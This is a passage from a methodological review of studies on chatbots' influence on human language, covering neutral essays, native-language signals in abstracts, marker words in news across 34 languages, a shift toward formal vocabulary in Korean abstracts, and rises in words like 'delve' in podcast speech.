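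Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, with 55 randomly given access to a chatbot. Among those who had the chatbot generate much of their text, the share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. These heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

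The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, in which case the chatbot didn't make them neutral. The 28 lighter users wrote essays much like those of the group without a chatbot. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without it would be a fairer test.

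### Traces of an author's native language

If chatbots erase signs of who wrote a text, it should be getting harder to tell an author's native language from published English. Utami and Sasano tested this in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), using computational linguistics abstracts by native speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They inferred each author's language from names and affiliations, and trained two open models on older arXiv abstracts to recognise it. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

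| Abstracts published | Qwen3 accuracy | Gemma 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016–2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023–2025 | 63% | 59% |

The largest drop came before ChatGPT, around the time Google introduced neural machine translation in 2016. That drop was significant for both models, but the later one was not significant for either. Utami and Sasano conclude that academic English was already becoming more uniform before chatbots arrived. Better translation is a plausible reason, though the only evidence for it is the timing.

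The later drop may still be real. The researchers used only 50 abstracts per language in each period and duplicated some papers where they had too few. Even ignoring the duplicates, the 95% interval for Qwen3 runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about five, so the study can't rule out a second drop as large as the first. The last period also covers only three years, while the first covers everything up to 2015.

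The results also differed by language. Between the last two periods, Gemma 3's F1 score for British English fell from 0.44 to 0.24, mostly because it misclassified British authors as American. Its score for Chinese rose from 0.74 to 0.89. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use different chatbots, but they have no data on which tools the authors they studied used.

When the researchers had chatbots rewrite the oldest abstracts, the classifiers' scores fell more than they had between the first period and the last. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, for example, Qwen3's F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.46. If most authors had accepted complete rewrites since 2023, the drop between the two periods would probably have been much larger.

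The language groups became more alike in some features. European authors had used "the" and "a" more often than East Asian authors, whose native languages lack articles, but after 2022 their use fell towards the East Asian level. This fits the more compact phrasing that Hubarava and Ineichen found in abstracts. It also suggests that the groups are converging on a style typical of chatbots rather than the style of native English speakers.

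### Richer vocabulary, similar papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It compared the 2021–2023 conferences with those of 2024–2026, whose authors could all have used ChatGPT. Vocabulary became more varied, with one measure, roughly how many words a paper runs before it starts to repeat itself, rising by 18.9%. Sentence lengths varied within papers as much as before. Kosch and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Sourati's.

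But these measures describe variety *within* each paper, whereas homogenisation is a loss of variety *between* papers. If every author adopted the same large vocabulary, each paper would become more varied even as the papers became more alike. Sourati and colleagues found that the averages of their complexity features rose while the variances fell, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

Kosch and colleagues used one measure that compares papers directly. They drew 25 papers from each year, cut each to 2,000 words, and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, was between 0.42% and 0.45% each year from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026.

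Chatbots can't have started this rise, because authors submitted their papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020. Chatbots might have prolonged it, but that wouldn't explain the return to normal in 2026, when chatbot use was presumably highest. An earlier version of the analysis showed a decline instead, because 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 contained the publisher's permission notice. Bekkerman and colleagues found the same kind of error in biomedical papers.

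The shared-phrase measure also counts a phrase once whether it occurs in two papers or in all 25, and it can't detect authors converging on similar sentence structures with different words. Function words such as "of" and "across" are better evidence that style changed, because they have little to do with a paper's subject. A classifier using only these words distinguished papers from before and after the start of 2024 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The same method scored only 0.58 when the researchers split the papers at 2014 instead. CHI papers have therefore changed recognisably, but this doesn't show that they have become more alike. Calculating the variance of the same features across each year's papers would test that directly.

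## News and abstracts in languages other than English

Almost all the evidence so far comes from English. A change in English alone could have local causes, such as new advice from publishers or a shift in who writes in English. If newspapers in Finland, Greece and Brazil all started using their own words for "emphasize" more often at the same time, these local causes would be much less likely. Worldwide events such as the end of the pandemic could still affect many languages at once, but they would mostly change what people write about.

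Two studies from 2026 go furthest beyond English. Juzek examined news in 34 languages, and Lee examined Korean journal abstracts.

### Finding marker words in 34 languages

Most of these languages had no list of words that chatbots overuse, so Juzek made one for each by having the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, complete up to 100,000 halved news sentences from 2020 and 2021, as it had for English. Comparing the model's continuation with the journalist's own second half keeps the subject roughly constant. Software reduced each word to its dictionary form, and Juzek counted how many continuations had the word among their first 12. If the word appears in *c*<sub>M</sub> of the model's continuations and *c*<sub>H</sub> of the human ones, its score is

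ln[(*c*<sub>M</sub> + ½)/(*c*<sub>H</sub> + ½)]

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score finite for words that never appear in the human halves. For "emphasize", with counts of 5,180 and 16, the score is ln(314), or 5.75. The 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs became the language's marker words.

The top English word, "additionally", shows a weakness in this design. It appeared in 421 of the model's continuations and in none of the journalists'. But journalists used it about 15 times per million words in this collection, so 1.2 million words of their text should have contained about 18 examples. It was probably missing because "additionally" usually opens a sentence, and the journalists' continuations were only the second halves of sentences, while the model could finish the sentence and begin another.

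Six of the top ten words on the Spanish list are ordinary plural nouns, such as *organizaciones* and *empresas* ("companies"), which supposedly never appeared in the human-written halves. The software should have reduced plurals to the singular but evidently didn't always do so. Some of the words Juzek tracked may therefore reflect quirks of the method more than the model's word use.

### The same ideas in different languages

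Juzek uses "convergence" to mean that the model overuses words with similar meanings in different languages. Juzek translated the top 200 words for each language and looked for three ideas that stood out in English. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" appeared in 24 of the 34 lists, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a match. French *marquer* ("mark") counted as a match for "emphasize", and German *modern* for "innovative". Juzek also ran a more formal test, using embeddings to find the closest match in meaning for each of the top 20 English words among the top 200 words of each other language. The average similarity was 0.730, compared with 0.668 for random English words of the same types (*p* = 0.006). But the embeddings were a crude measure of meaning. English "emphasize" had a higher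 similarity to the Dutch word for "finish" (0.65) than to *beklemtonen*, which means "emphasize" (0.47).

Both tests suggest that the model has some of the same habits in many languages. Juzek suggests that preferences learned mostly from English carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages. But every list came from one model, so the convergence doesn't show how people write, and other companies' models may have different habits. On English text, the model's word scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Anthropic's Haiku, but at only 0.46 with those of Google's Gemini.

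### How far news writing has changed

Juzek also compared how often the marker words appeared in news writing in 2020–2021 and in 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The largest increases were in Romanian (88.9%), German (70.8%) and Czech (49.7%), while the increase in English was 25.5%. The largest falls were in Persian (33.2%), Japanese (29.9%) and Korean (22.2%).

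All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the falls, but in a collection of 7.1 billion words even tiny changes can be significant. The agreement between languages is better evidence. In 28 of the 34, the marker words rose more, or fell less, than baseline words that the model and the journalists used equally often. If each language were a coin toss, 28 or more would come out this way about once in 10,000 tries. However, the languages aren't fully independent, because all the text came from one collection of web news, and its mix of sources may have changed for many languages at once. Juzek couldn't check this because the sentences aren't labelled by newspaper.

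The average rise of 15.1% shrinks to 9.9% with 50 marker words per language instead of 20. Some of the rise would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Juzek tracked selected words for ideas such as "emphasize" and "importance" in ten languages with data back to 2012. Many were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, though their use grew faster afterwards. The baseline words don't correct for this, because Juzek didn't match them to the marker words by earlier trend.

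The change is also small in absolute terms. "Emphasize" rose from 17.9 to 25.7 uses per million words of English news, or about one extra use per 130,000 words.

### Splitting Korean words into parts

Lee applied the excess-word method to 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2,282 journals, published between 2018 and August 2026. AI agents wrote all of the study's code and English text under Lee's direction. Lee has published the code and frequency tables, so others can check the counts.

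Korean attaches endings to words, so a single verb has many written forms. *Tamguhada* ("explore") can appear as *tamguhanda*, *tamguhamyeo* or *tamguhal*, depending on its role in the sentence. A program that treats everything between two spaces as a word would count these forms separately. If a verb rose from 4% to 12% of abstracts, with its uses split evenly among eight forms, each form would rise only from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

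Lee therefore used a program that splits Korean words into their meaningful parts, or morphemes, and dropped the grammatical endings. But this also splits *gujojeok* ("structural") into *gujo* ("structure") and *-jeok* (roughly "-al"). Counting these parts separately would make more frequent use of the adjective "structural" look like more research on structures, so Lee rejoined such pairs before counting.

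### A more formal Korean

Korean has many formal words built from Chinese roots alongside plainer native ones, much as English has "ascertain" alongside "find out". Since 2024, abstracts have moved towards the formal words. Linguists call a change of this kind a register shift. The table shows the share of abstracts containing each word in 2026, and the share expected from a straight line through 2018–2022:

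| Word | Meaning | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sisahada* | suggest, imply | 5.3% | 21.4% |
| *hwagindoeda* | be confirmed | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| *gujojeok* | structural | 2.5% | 15.1% |
| *dansunhada* | mere, simple | 1.1% | 12.3% |
| *salpyeoboda* | take a look at | 23.4% | 9.9% |
| *araboda* | look into | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| *mani* | a lot | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The formal words seem to have replaced the plain ones within individual abstracts. In 2019, *salpyeoboda* was about equally common in abstracts with and without the main rising words (20.8% and 20.3%). In 2026, it appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising word and 12.7% of those without one. Chatbots rewriting whole abstracts would produce this pattern, but authors who had adopted the formal style could also produce it.

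Lee tested whether chatbots favour these words by having five models write Korean abstracts from the titles of 2019 papers. Three of the models, when writing at about the usual length, used *sisahada* in 27 to 41% of abstracts and *araboda* in none. But no model used *gujojeok* in more than 6% of abstracts, compared with 15% of real ones. Lee acknowledges that this word may have spread because human fashion changed, in which case fashion may also have contributed to the other increases.

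### The same test on years before chatbots

Lee also ran the method on 2020, 2021 and 2022, when any gap had to be false. The table compares the largest false gaps with the real ones, in percentage points. Predictions get worse further from the baseline years, so each row compares gaps from predictions made equally far ahead.

| Year | Years after baseline | Single word: false gap | Single word: real gap | Group of words: false gap | Group of words: real gap |
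|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no group | no group |
| 2024 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 20.6 |
| 2026 | 4 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 33.0 |

"No group" means that no word rose enough to qualify, which also happened in 12 of the 19 trials on earlier years. Unlike Kobak and colleagues, Lee chose the words for the real groups from half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so a chance rise in the first half would not inflate the measurement in the second.

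The single-word columns count only words at least 1.5 times as common as expected. Without that rule, small drifts in very common words produce false gaps of up to 6.3 points, still well below 16.1. The 2026 estimate projects four years ahead from five baseline years. Lee couldn't reproduce those exact conditions because the data start in 2017. The only four-year test had two baseline years, which should make its errors larger.

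These trials make it very unlikely that a bad projection explains the Korean shift, but they can't show who or what caused it. Some of the 47 words in the 2026 group may also reflect changing topics. When Lee kept only the 12 words that three language models all classified as stylistic, the gap fell from 33.0 to 14.7 points, partly because a smaller group of words appears in fewer abstracts.

### English changed first

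Most of the Korean articles also have an English abstract, so the two languages can be compared across the same authors, journals and subjects. In the English abstracts, chatbot words were already above trend in 2023. "Crucial", for example, appeared in 2.2% of them, when 0.7% was expected. The Korean abstracts didn't change until the second half of 2024. A general change in these scholars' taste would probably have appeared in both languages at about the same time.

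The delay may be partly because authors first used chatbots for help with a foreign language. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that AI-assisted writing in biomedical papers tended to grow more in countries where adults' English was weaker (rank correlation −0.65). Early chatbots may also have written worse Korean than English.

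The delay also helps reconcile the two studies, because Juzek's data end in 2024 and so would have missed most of a Korean shift that began late that year. Lee adds that journalists and scholars use different formal words. Both points could explain why Korean news showed no increase, but not why it showed a fall of 22%. A change in the mix of news sources remains a likely explanation for the fall.

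### Translation and translated markers

Korean authors might write in English with a chatbot and then have software translate the result. To test whether this explains the shift, Lee had three models translate English abstracts into Korean. Between 31% and 34% of the translations contained one of the 47 marker words, compared with 60% of real 2026 abstracts, so such translation can't account for the shift by itself. Lee also points out that some typical marks of translated Korean have become rarer. For instance, the plural ending *-deul* appeared in 58% of abstracts in 2019 but 33% in 2026. This is weaker evidence, because *-deul* was also less common in the models' translations than in the 2019 abstracts.

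It is less clear whether the Korean shift extends to articles whose English abstracts were written without a chatbot. In 2026, 47% of articles with no English marker words contained a Korean marker word, up from about 25% before ChatGPT. But a chatbot can write an English abstract without using any marker words. When Lee corrected for this using the writing patterns of two 2026 models, the 47% fell to between 21% and 26%, about the level before ChatGPT. With a 2024 Korean model, it fell only to 45%.

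Lee concludes that most of the Korean markers aren't translations of English ones such as "delve", with "emphasize" as the main exception. This may understate the overlap, because words for "mere" and "framework" became more common in both the Korean and the English abstracts of these articles. Still, translating a well-known list of English markers would be a poor way to find Korean ones. By 2026, the Korean words for "explore" and "emphasize" had fallen to about 1.2 times their expected frequency, while *sisahada* was four times as frequent as expected.

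### Small collections and unequal use

A similar shift can be impossible to confirm in a smaller language. Lee also analysed 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts, in which the word for "emphasize" reached 4.0% in 2025, compared with an expected 0.4%. But the same method gave a false gap of 9.1 percentage points for the phrase "this article" in 2022, because the collection was small and its mix of journals kept changing. Lee therefore did not estimate chatbot use in Vietnamese.

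Languages also differ in how much chatbot text their readers see. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text grew 3 percentage points a year faster among English-only pages than among pages without English up to January 2025, and 6 points a year faster after that. Their detector is less reliable outside English, so the true difference could be smaller.

Even frequent chatbot users may see little chatbot text in their own language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared the share of users in each country who mostly wrote to a chatbot in English with estimates of how many people there know English. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, English was more common among chatbot users than the estimates suggested, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally less common. Korean or Swahili speakers who consult a chatbot in English are more likely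 to pick up an English word such as "crucial" than its equivalent in their own language, and a study of Korean or Swahili text would miss that influence.

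## Chatbot words in unscripted podcast speech

Word counts in English or Korean writing can't show whether people have internalised chatbot words or used a chatbot to write the text. Unscripted conversation is better evidence of internalisation because people choose their words as they talk, with no time to consult a chatbot.

Speech loses this advantage when people read from a script. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot text has risen steadily since 2022 in written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish Parliament. They note that politicians may also read out speeches that a chatbot wrote.

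An early study of speech, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared more than 30,000 abstracts with about 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both, but the rise was smaller in the talks. The researchers acknowledge that speakers may have used a chatbot to prepare. They also found that the subtitles for one conference mostly had "ok" in 2021 and 2022 but "okay" in 2023 and 2024, so a change in transcription can look like a change in speech.

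*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of speech. It began with academic talks on YouTube and later added podcasts. The July 2026 version has more podcasts and a stricter test of spontaneity than the earlier versions the press covered, and its results differ.

### Finding spontaneous conversations

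Yakura's team sampled 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They used software to distinguish the speakers in ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept the 931,450 episodes with at least two speakers and at least four exchanges.

Two people can also read a script together, so the researchers added a second filter. Three research assistants, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated 399 episodes from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous). They based their ratings on slips such as "um", repetitions and self-corrections, and counted a 30-second clip as spontaneous if it had at least five. The team then trained a classifier on the sound of these episodes and kept only episodes that the classifier scored above 3. The classifier was about 90% accurate on rated episodes held back from training. The final collection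 has 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software. They had noticed that "um" became unnaturally common in YouTube's own transcripts from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription model. They also had a language model check the meaning of each target word in context, because "swift", for example, might refer to Taylor Swift, a programming language or a banking network.

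The spontaneity filter, however, checks only about 12 minutes from the middle of an episode, while the word counts cover the whole episode, which lasts 54 minutes on average. An episode counts as containing "delve" even if the word occurs only in a scripted introduction or an advertisement. A host could have asked ChatGPT to write either one, so part of any measured rise may reflect direct use of ChatGPT. Counting only words from the minutes that passed the filter would help to show how large that part is.

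### Scoring ChatGPT's preferences

To decide which words to follow, the team had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish, improve or clarify thousands of scientific abstracts. If a word appears in a share *p*<sub>H</sub> of the human originals and *p*<sub>G</sub> of the edited versions, its score is

ln[*p*<sub>G</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>G</sub>)] − ln[*p*<sub>H</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>)]

If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions, its odds rise about 25-fold, from about 0.01 to 0.25, so its score is ln(25), or 3.2. Nobody knows which models and requests people use most, so the researchers averaged over many possible mixtures of them. "Delve" scored highest, above 4, meaning editing multiplied its odds by at least 55.

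Newer models use "delve" less. When revising arXiv abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of the word about 380-fold and GPT-4o raised them 40-fold, while GPT-5 lowered them to 0.7 times their original level.

### A synthetic control from other words

The researchers then used a synthetic control as the counterfactual for each word. This is a weighted average of other words, called donors, whose use matched the target word's before ChatGPT's release.

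The invented example below has two donors. The numbers are episodes per 1,000 that contain each word.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Donor B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Half A, half B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Marker word | 15 | 16 | 17 | 24 |

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Giving each donor a weight of 0.5 reproduces the marker word's history exactly. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 14, 15.2 and 16.4, which is too low every year. The synthetic control is therefore an equal mix of the two donors. It predicts 17 for 2024, and the marker word's actual figure of 24 is 41% higher.

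Extending the marker word's own trend would have predicted 19. The synthetic control gives a different prediction because it also uses data on the donor words from after 2022. This helps separate an effect of ChatGPT from changes in the podcasts themselves. If episodes became longer, for example, most words, including the donors, would appear in more of them, so the synthetic control's prediction would rise too.

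Yakura and colleagues used the logarithms of monthly frequencies and matched them over the six years before ChatGPT's release. For each target word, they chose 100 candidate donors from words that ChatGPT neither strongly favours nor avoids. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the target. If people started saying "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and using it as a donor would exaggerate the rise in "delve".

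The counterfactual for "delve" was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with small amounts of six other words. Their only connection to "delve" is that their combined use followed a similar course before ChatGPT.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its counterfactual level from December 2023 to May 2024. By the winter of 2025–26, it was below the counterfactual level. The table shows the results for each group of podcasts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

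| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

The evidence for a rise is strong in science and technology, and weaker in education and business. Yakura and colleagues suggest that the word was spreading from the fields with the most exposure to chatbot text. The order of the estimates fits this, but the intervals overlap so much that the differences between fields could be due to chance.

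A few hosts who often use chatbot words don't explain the rise. The episodes come from 38,294 shows, and the largest show contributes 0.46% of the episodes. In science and technology podcasts, the rate of "delve" per word rose by a factor of about 1.5 with or without the ten shows that used it most.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, soon after the word became notorious and around the time GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 for free users. Less exposure to the word could explain a return to normal use, but a fall below normal would need an additional cause, such as speakers avoiding a word that now sounded like a chatbot. Scripted introductions could also contribute, because newer models tend to remove "delve" when they edit.

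The later figures are less certain than they look, though. Only the all-categories sample has an interval that excludes zero, and by then the counterfactual was a projection more than three years ahead. In that sample and in sports, the word ended more than a third below its counterfactual without having clearly risen first. People may have started avoiding the word without ever having used it more, or the donors may have stopped predicting its use well.

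AI-generated podcasts could also have affected the later figures. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) says Google introduced them in September 2024 as a feature of its research tool NotebookLM, and describes them as made for a single listener. *PodEval* (2025) notes that people praised these two-person conversations for sounding natural, so any that reached a podcast catalogue might pass a filter for spontaneous dialogue. They can't have affected the 44% figure, because the period it covers ended in May 2024.

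### The words ChatGPT likes most

One word could rise for many reasons, so the team ran the same analysis on 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. For each word, they calculated the monthly difference between its observed and counterfactual log frequencies, then fitted an interrupted time series like Hubarava and Ineichen's, but without the sudden jump. A positive change in slope at ChatGPT's release, written *β*<sub>post</sub> and measured per year, means that the word's frequency started to rise relative to its counterfactual, or rose faster than before.

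Of the 36 words in the top 1% by ChatGPT preference, 28 rose and eight fell. The rise was credible for 13 words, meaning that the 95% interval for *β*<sub>post</sub> was entirely above zero, and the fall was credible for two. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" rose and stayed high, unlike "delve". "Underscore" fell, although it was among the words that grew most in scientific papers.

The average slope grew as the researchers narrowed the group to words that ChatGPT preferred more strongly:

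| Words included | Average *β*<sub>post</sub> |
|---|---|
| All 3,535 | +0.004 |
| Top 10% | +0.013 |
| Top 5% | +0.015 |
| Top 2% | +0.025 |
| Top 1% | +0.030 |
| Top 1% without "delve" | +0.027 |

When the researchers shuffled the preference scores among the words, the average for the top 1% exceeded 0.013 only about 5% of the time. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it doesn't depend on "delve".

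The typical effect was modest. These slopes are in base-10 logarithms, so a slope of 0.030 means that a word's use grew about 7% a year relative to its counterfactual, or 11% over the 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word peaked about 50% above its counterfactual, but a peak is a poor guide to a word's usual level.

Choosing words by their preference scores helped separate ChatGPT's influence from other causes of change, such as the end of the pandemic and the growth of machine learning. When the team looked for the clearest changes among all the words, the largest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", and the rises included "gpu" and "python".

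Scientific American illustrated an earlier version of the study with charts of "delve", "boast", "swift", "inquiry" and "meticulous", many of which showed sharp increases after ChatGPT's release. In the newer version, "swift" and "inquiry" no longer show a credible change. The charts stopped in 2024, so they couldn't show how far "delve" later fell.

Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. The bottom 1% had an average slope of −0.002, well within the range expected by chance. But in scientific papers, some plain words such as "show" have declined. A chatbot that edits a paper replaces some words with others, so direct use should make some words more common and others rarer. Someone who often reads "meticulous" may start to say it without giving up "careful". The lack of declines in speech therefore fits internalisation, though the effect on any one plain word may also have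 been too small to detect.

### False words and false dates

To test whether the gap for "delve" was unusual, the researchers treated each of its 100 donor words as if it were a marker word and built a synthetic control for it in the same way. They then divided each word's average squared gap after the release by its average squared gap before, to adjust for words that were hard to match from the start.

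The ratio for "delve" was 4.18, and none of the 100 donors had one as high. If *r* placebo words out of *n* match or beat the real one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

With *r* at 0 and *n* at 100, this gives 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value the test can produce. The result was the same in a separate collection of 360,445 YouTube videos of academic talks.

The team also tried other ways of building the counterfactual for "delve". Using ordinary words as donors, without the filters for meaning and ChatGPT preference, gave a *p*-value of 0.050. Weighting the donors by similarity instead of finding the best-fitting mixture gave 0.040. With only ten donors, "delve" again ranked above every placebo, and the *p*-value was 0.091, the lowest possible with that many donors.

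For the placebo test on dates, the researchers moved the supposed release date month by month and recalculated the average slope for the top 1% of words, each time using the 24 months before the date and the 18 months after. For the 28 dates whose windows ended before ChatGPT existed, the slope averaged 0.0004. The slope was 0.033 at the true date and peaked at 0.042 when the supposed date was September 2023. A peak some months after the release makes sense if people needed time to start using ChatGPT and pick up its words.

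The *p*-value of 0.034 (1/29) is again the lowest possible. But the 28 false dates aren't independent tests, because the windows for neighbouring dates share 17 of their 18 later months, and all the later windows together cover less than four years. The test shows that these words weren't already accelerating in the years before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT merely joined a trend. It can't rule out another cause that began at about the same time.

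### Donors and topics that ChatGPT may have affected

A synthetic control works only if the event doesn't affect the donors. Yakura and colleagues consider this their most demanding assumption, because ChatGPT might influence all words to some extent. They chose neutral donor words to reduce the risk, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

The two-donor example shows that the error could go in either direction. Suppose ChatGPT raised donor A from 12 to 16 in 2024. The true counterfactual would then be 15, and the marker word would be 60% above it instead of 41%. If ChatGPT had instead lowered donor B from 22 to 18, the true counterfactual would be 19 and the excess only 26%.

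The researchers reply that even if the donors were affected, the gap would still reflect a difference between words ChatGPT prefers and words it neither prefers nor avoids. This is a good defence of the claim that ChatGPT's preferences reached speech, but a weaker defence of the exact 44% figure.

The use of donor words can also change for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. "Dose" makes up a fifth of the counterfactual for "delve", and podcasters may have used it less after the pandemic. If this had made "dose" 30% rarer, the counterfactual would be about 7% too low, and the excess for "delve" would shrink from 44% to 34%. The placebo tests suggest that such errors seldom produce a gap as unusual as the one for "delve".

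A change of topic is a more plausible explanation for some of the other words. Science and technology podcasts presumably talked more about AI after ChatGPT came out. Yakura and colleagues argue that the words ChatGPT prefers have no obvious connection with language models. That seems right for "meticulous" and "boast", but people call new AI systems "groundbreaking" or say they have "surpassed" human performance. The placebo dates can't rule this out, because the surge in talk about AI began with ChatGPT's release. Repeating the analysis on episodes that never mention AI would be a better test.

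Podcasters also talked about "delve" itself once it became known as a sign of ChatGPT. The check on meanings might not remove these remarks, since the word keeps its dictionary sense in them. The remarks could have raised the count in the spring of 2024, but they can't explain the rise in words that few people were discussing.

The authors list other limits too. They studied only English, and podcast hosts and guests aren't typical of the population. The main result also comes from an unusual period when one company's models dominated. Chatbots now come from many companies, so a new word in conversation would be harder to trace to any one of them.

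### A smaller study of 17 podcasts

Anderson and colleagues studied 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts. They checked a sample episode of each podcast for unscripted speech. They then compared episodes from 2019–2021 with episodes from 2023–2025. Their list contained 34 words that had become more common in academic writing, and 20 of these occurred in the podcasts.

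As a group, these 20 words became significantly more common. Their average change in log frequency, weighted toward words with more data, was 0.210, a rise of about 23%. The frequency of a comparison group of 87 synonyms rose by only about 3%, which was not significant.

The true rise was probably smaller than reported. The researchers took the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but the published word rates imply about 10.9 million words before 2022 and 11.6 million after. Averaging the changes in those rates gives about 0.15 for the marker words, or a rise of 16%, and a fall of about 3% for the synonyms. Both differ from the reported results by about the amount expected if the test had compared raw counts without adjusting for the extra words. Correcting for this would still leave the rise in marker words significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.01.

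One long podcast accounts for much of the imbalance. The collection has 93 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview show from each period, but they contain 2.25 million words in the first and 3.61 million in the second. The show's share of all the words grew from 21% to 31%. If its guests said a word 20 times per million words and people on the other podcasts said it 10 times, the overall rate would rise by 8% without any change in how people speak. Calculating the change within each podcast and then averaging would remove this problem.

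### Why a 47% rise in "delve" wasn't significant

"Delve" rose 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words. The increase is close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found, but it wasn't statistically significant because the word is so rare. It appeared only about 32 times before 2022 and 50 times after.

If the rate hadn't changed, the 82 uses would have split in proportion to the number of words in each period, giving about 39.7 and 42.3. The chi-square test measures how far the real counts are from these:

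(32 − 39.7)²/39.7 + (50 − 42.3)²/42.3 ≈ 2.9

The test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. This one fell short, but it would have passed with the same rates and about a third more text. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 130%, so the study is compatible with no effect or with one much larger than Yakura's. The test also treats every use as independent, although a single guest might account for several.

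By these counts, a listener would hear little change. At 150 words a minute, "delve" would have come up about once in 38 hours of conversation before 2022 and once in 26 hours afterwards. In biomedical abstracts, by contrast, "delves" reached 28 times its expected frequency in 2024. Anderson and colleagues conclude from this kind of contrast that most of the rise in writing probably comes from direct use of chatbots.

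Some marker words became rarer in their podcasts. "Realm" fell by 18% and "crucial" by 25%, both significantly. "Groundbreaking" fell by 41%, but the word was too rare for the change to be significant. In Yakura's study, however, "crucial" and "groundbreaking" both rose credibly.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Anderson and colleagues compared raw rates, whereas Yakura's team compared each word with a counterfactual. If a word was already becoming rarer and then declined more slowly than expected, its raw rate would fall but still be above its counterfactual. The periods also differ. Yakura's main analysis ends in May 2024, while Anderson's later period runs into 2025 and averages over any rise and fall within it. With only 17 podcasts, a change of guests or subjects on a few of them could also have been enough to lower the rate of "crucial".

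## Experiments on whether people keep a chatbot's wording

The rise in podcasts of words typical of ChatGPT is consistent with people internalising them, but the recordings don't show which speakers had used ChatGPT or what they had read. In an experiment, researchers can control which words each person sees, then take the chatbot away and listen to how the person talks.

### Copying a partner's words

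People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words, which psychologists call alignment. If one person says "sofa", the other often says "sofa" too, even if they would normally say "couch". *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews several explanations. One is priming. Reading or hearing a word makes it easier to retrieve for a while, whoever is listening. Another is audience design, in which speakers reuse a partner's word because they expect that partner to understand it. Speakers may also reuse a partner's words to be polite.

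Under these explanations, a speaker could still use a primed word when later talking to someone else, but should stop using a word chosen to suit one partner once they are no longer talking to that partner.

In a 2004 experiment described in the review, participants typed the names of pictured objects to an unseen partner. A program produced all of the partner's messages, but some participants believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a computer. Each object had a name that most people prefer, such as "bench", and an acceptable but unusual one, such as "seat". Participants named the object twice, and each time the screen confirmed that the partner had understood. The partner then used the unusual name. When participants next named the object, they switched to the unusual name 67% of the time if they believed the partner was a computer and 15% if they believed it was a person.

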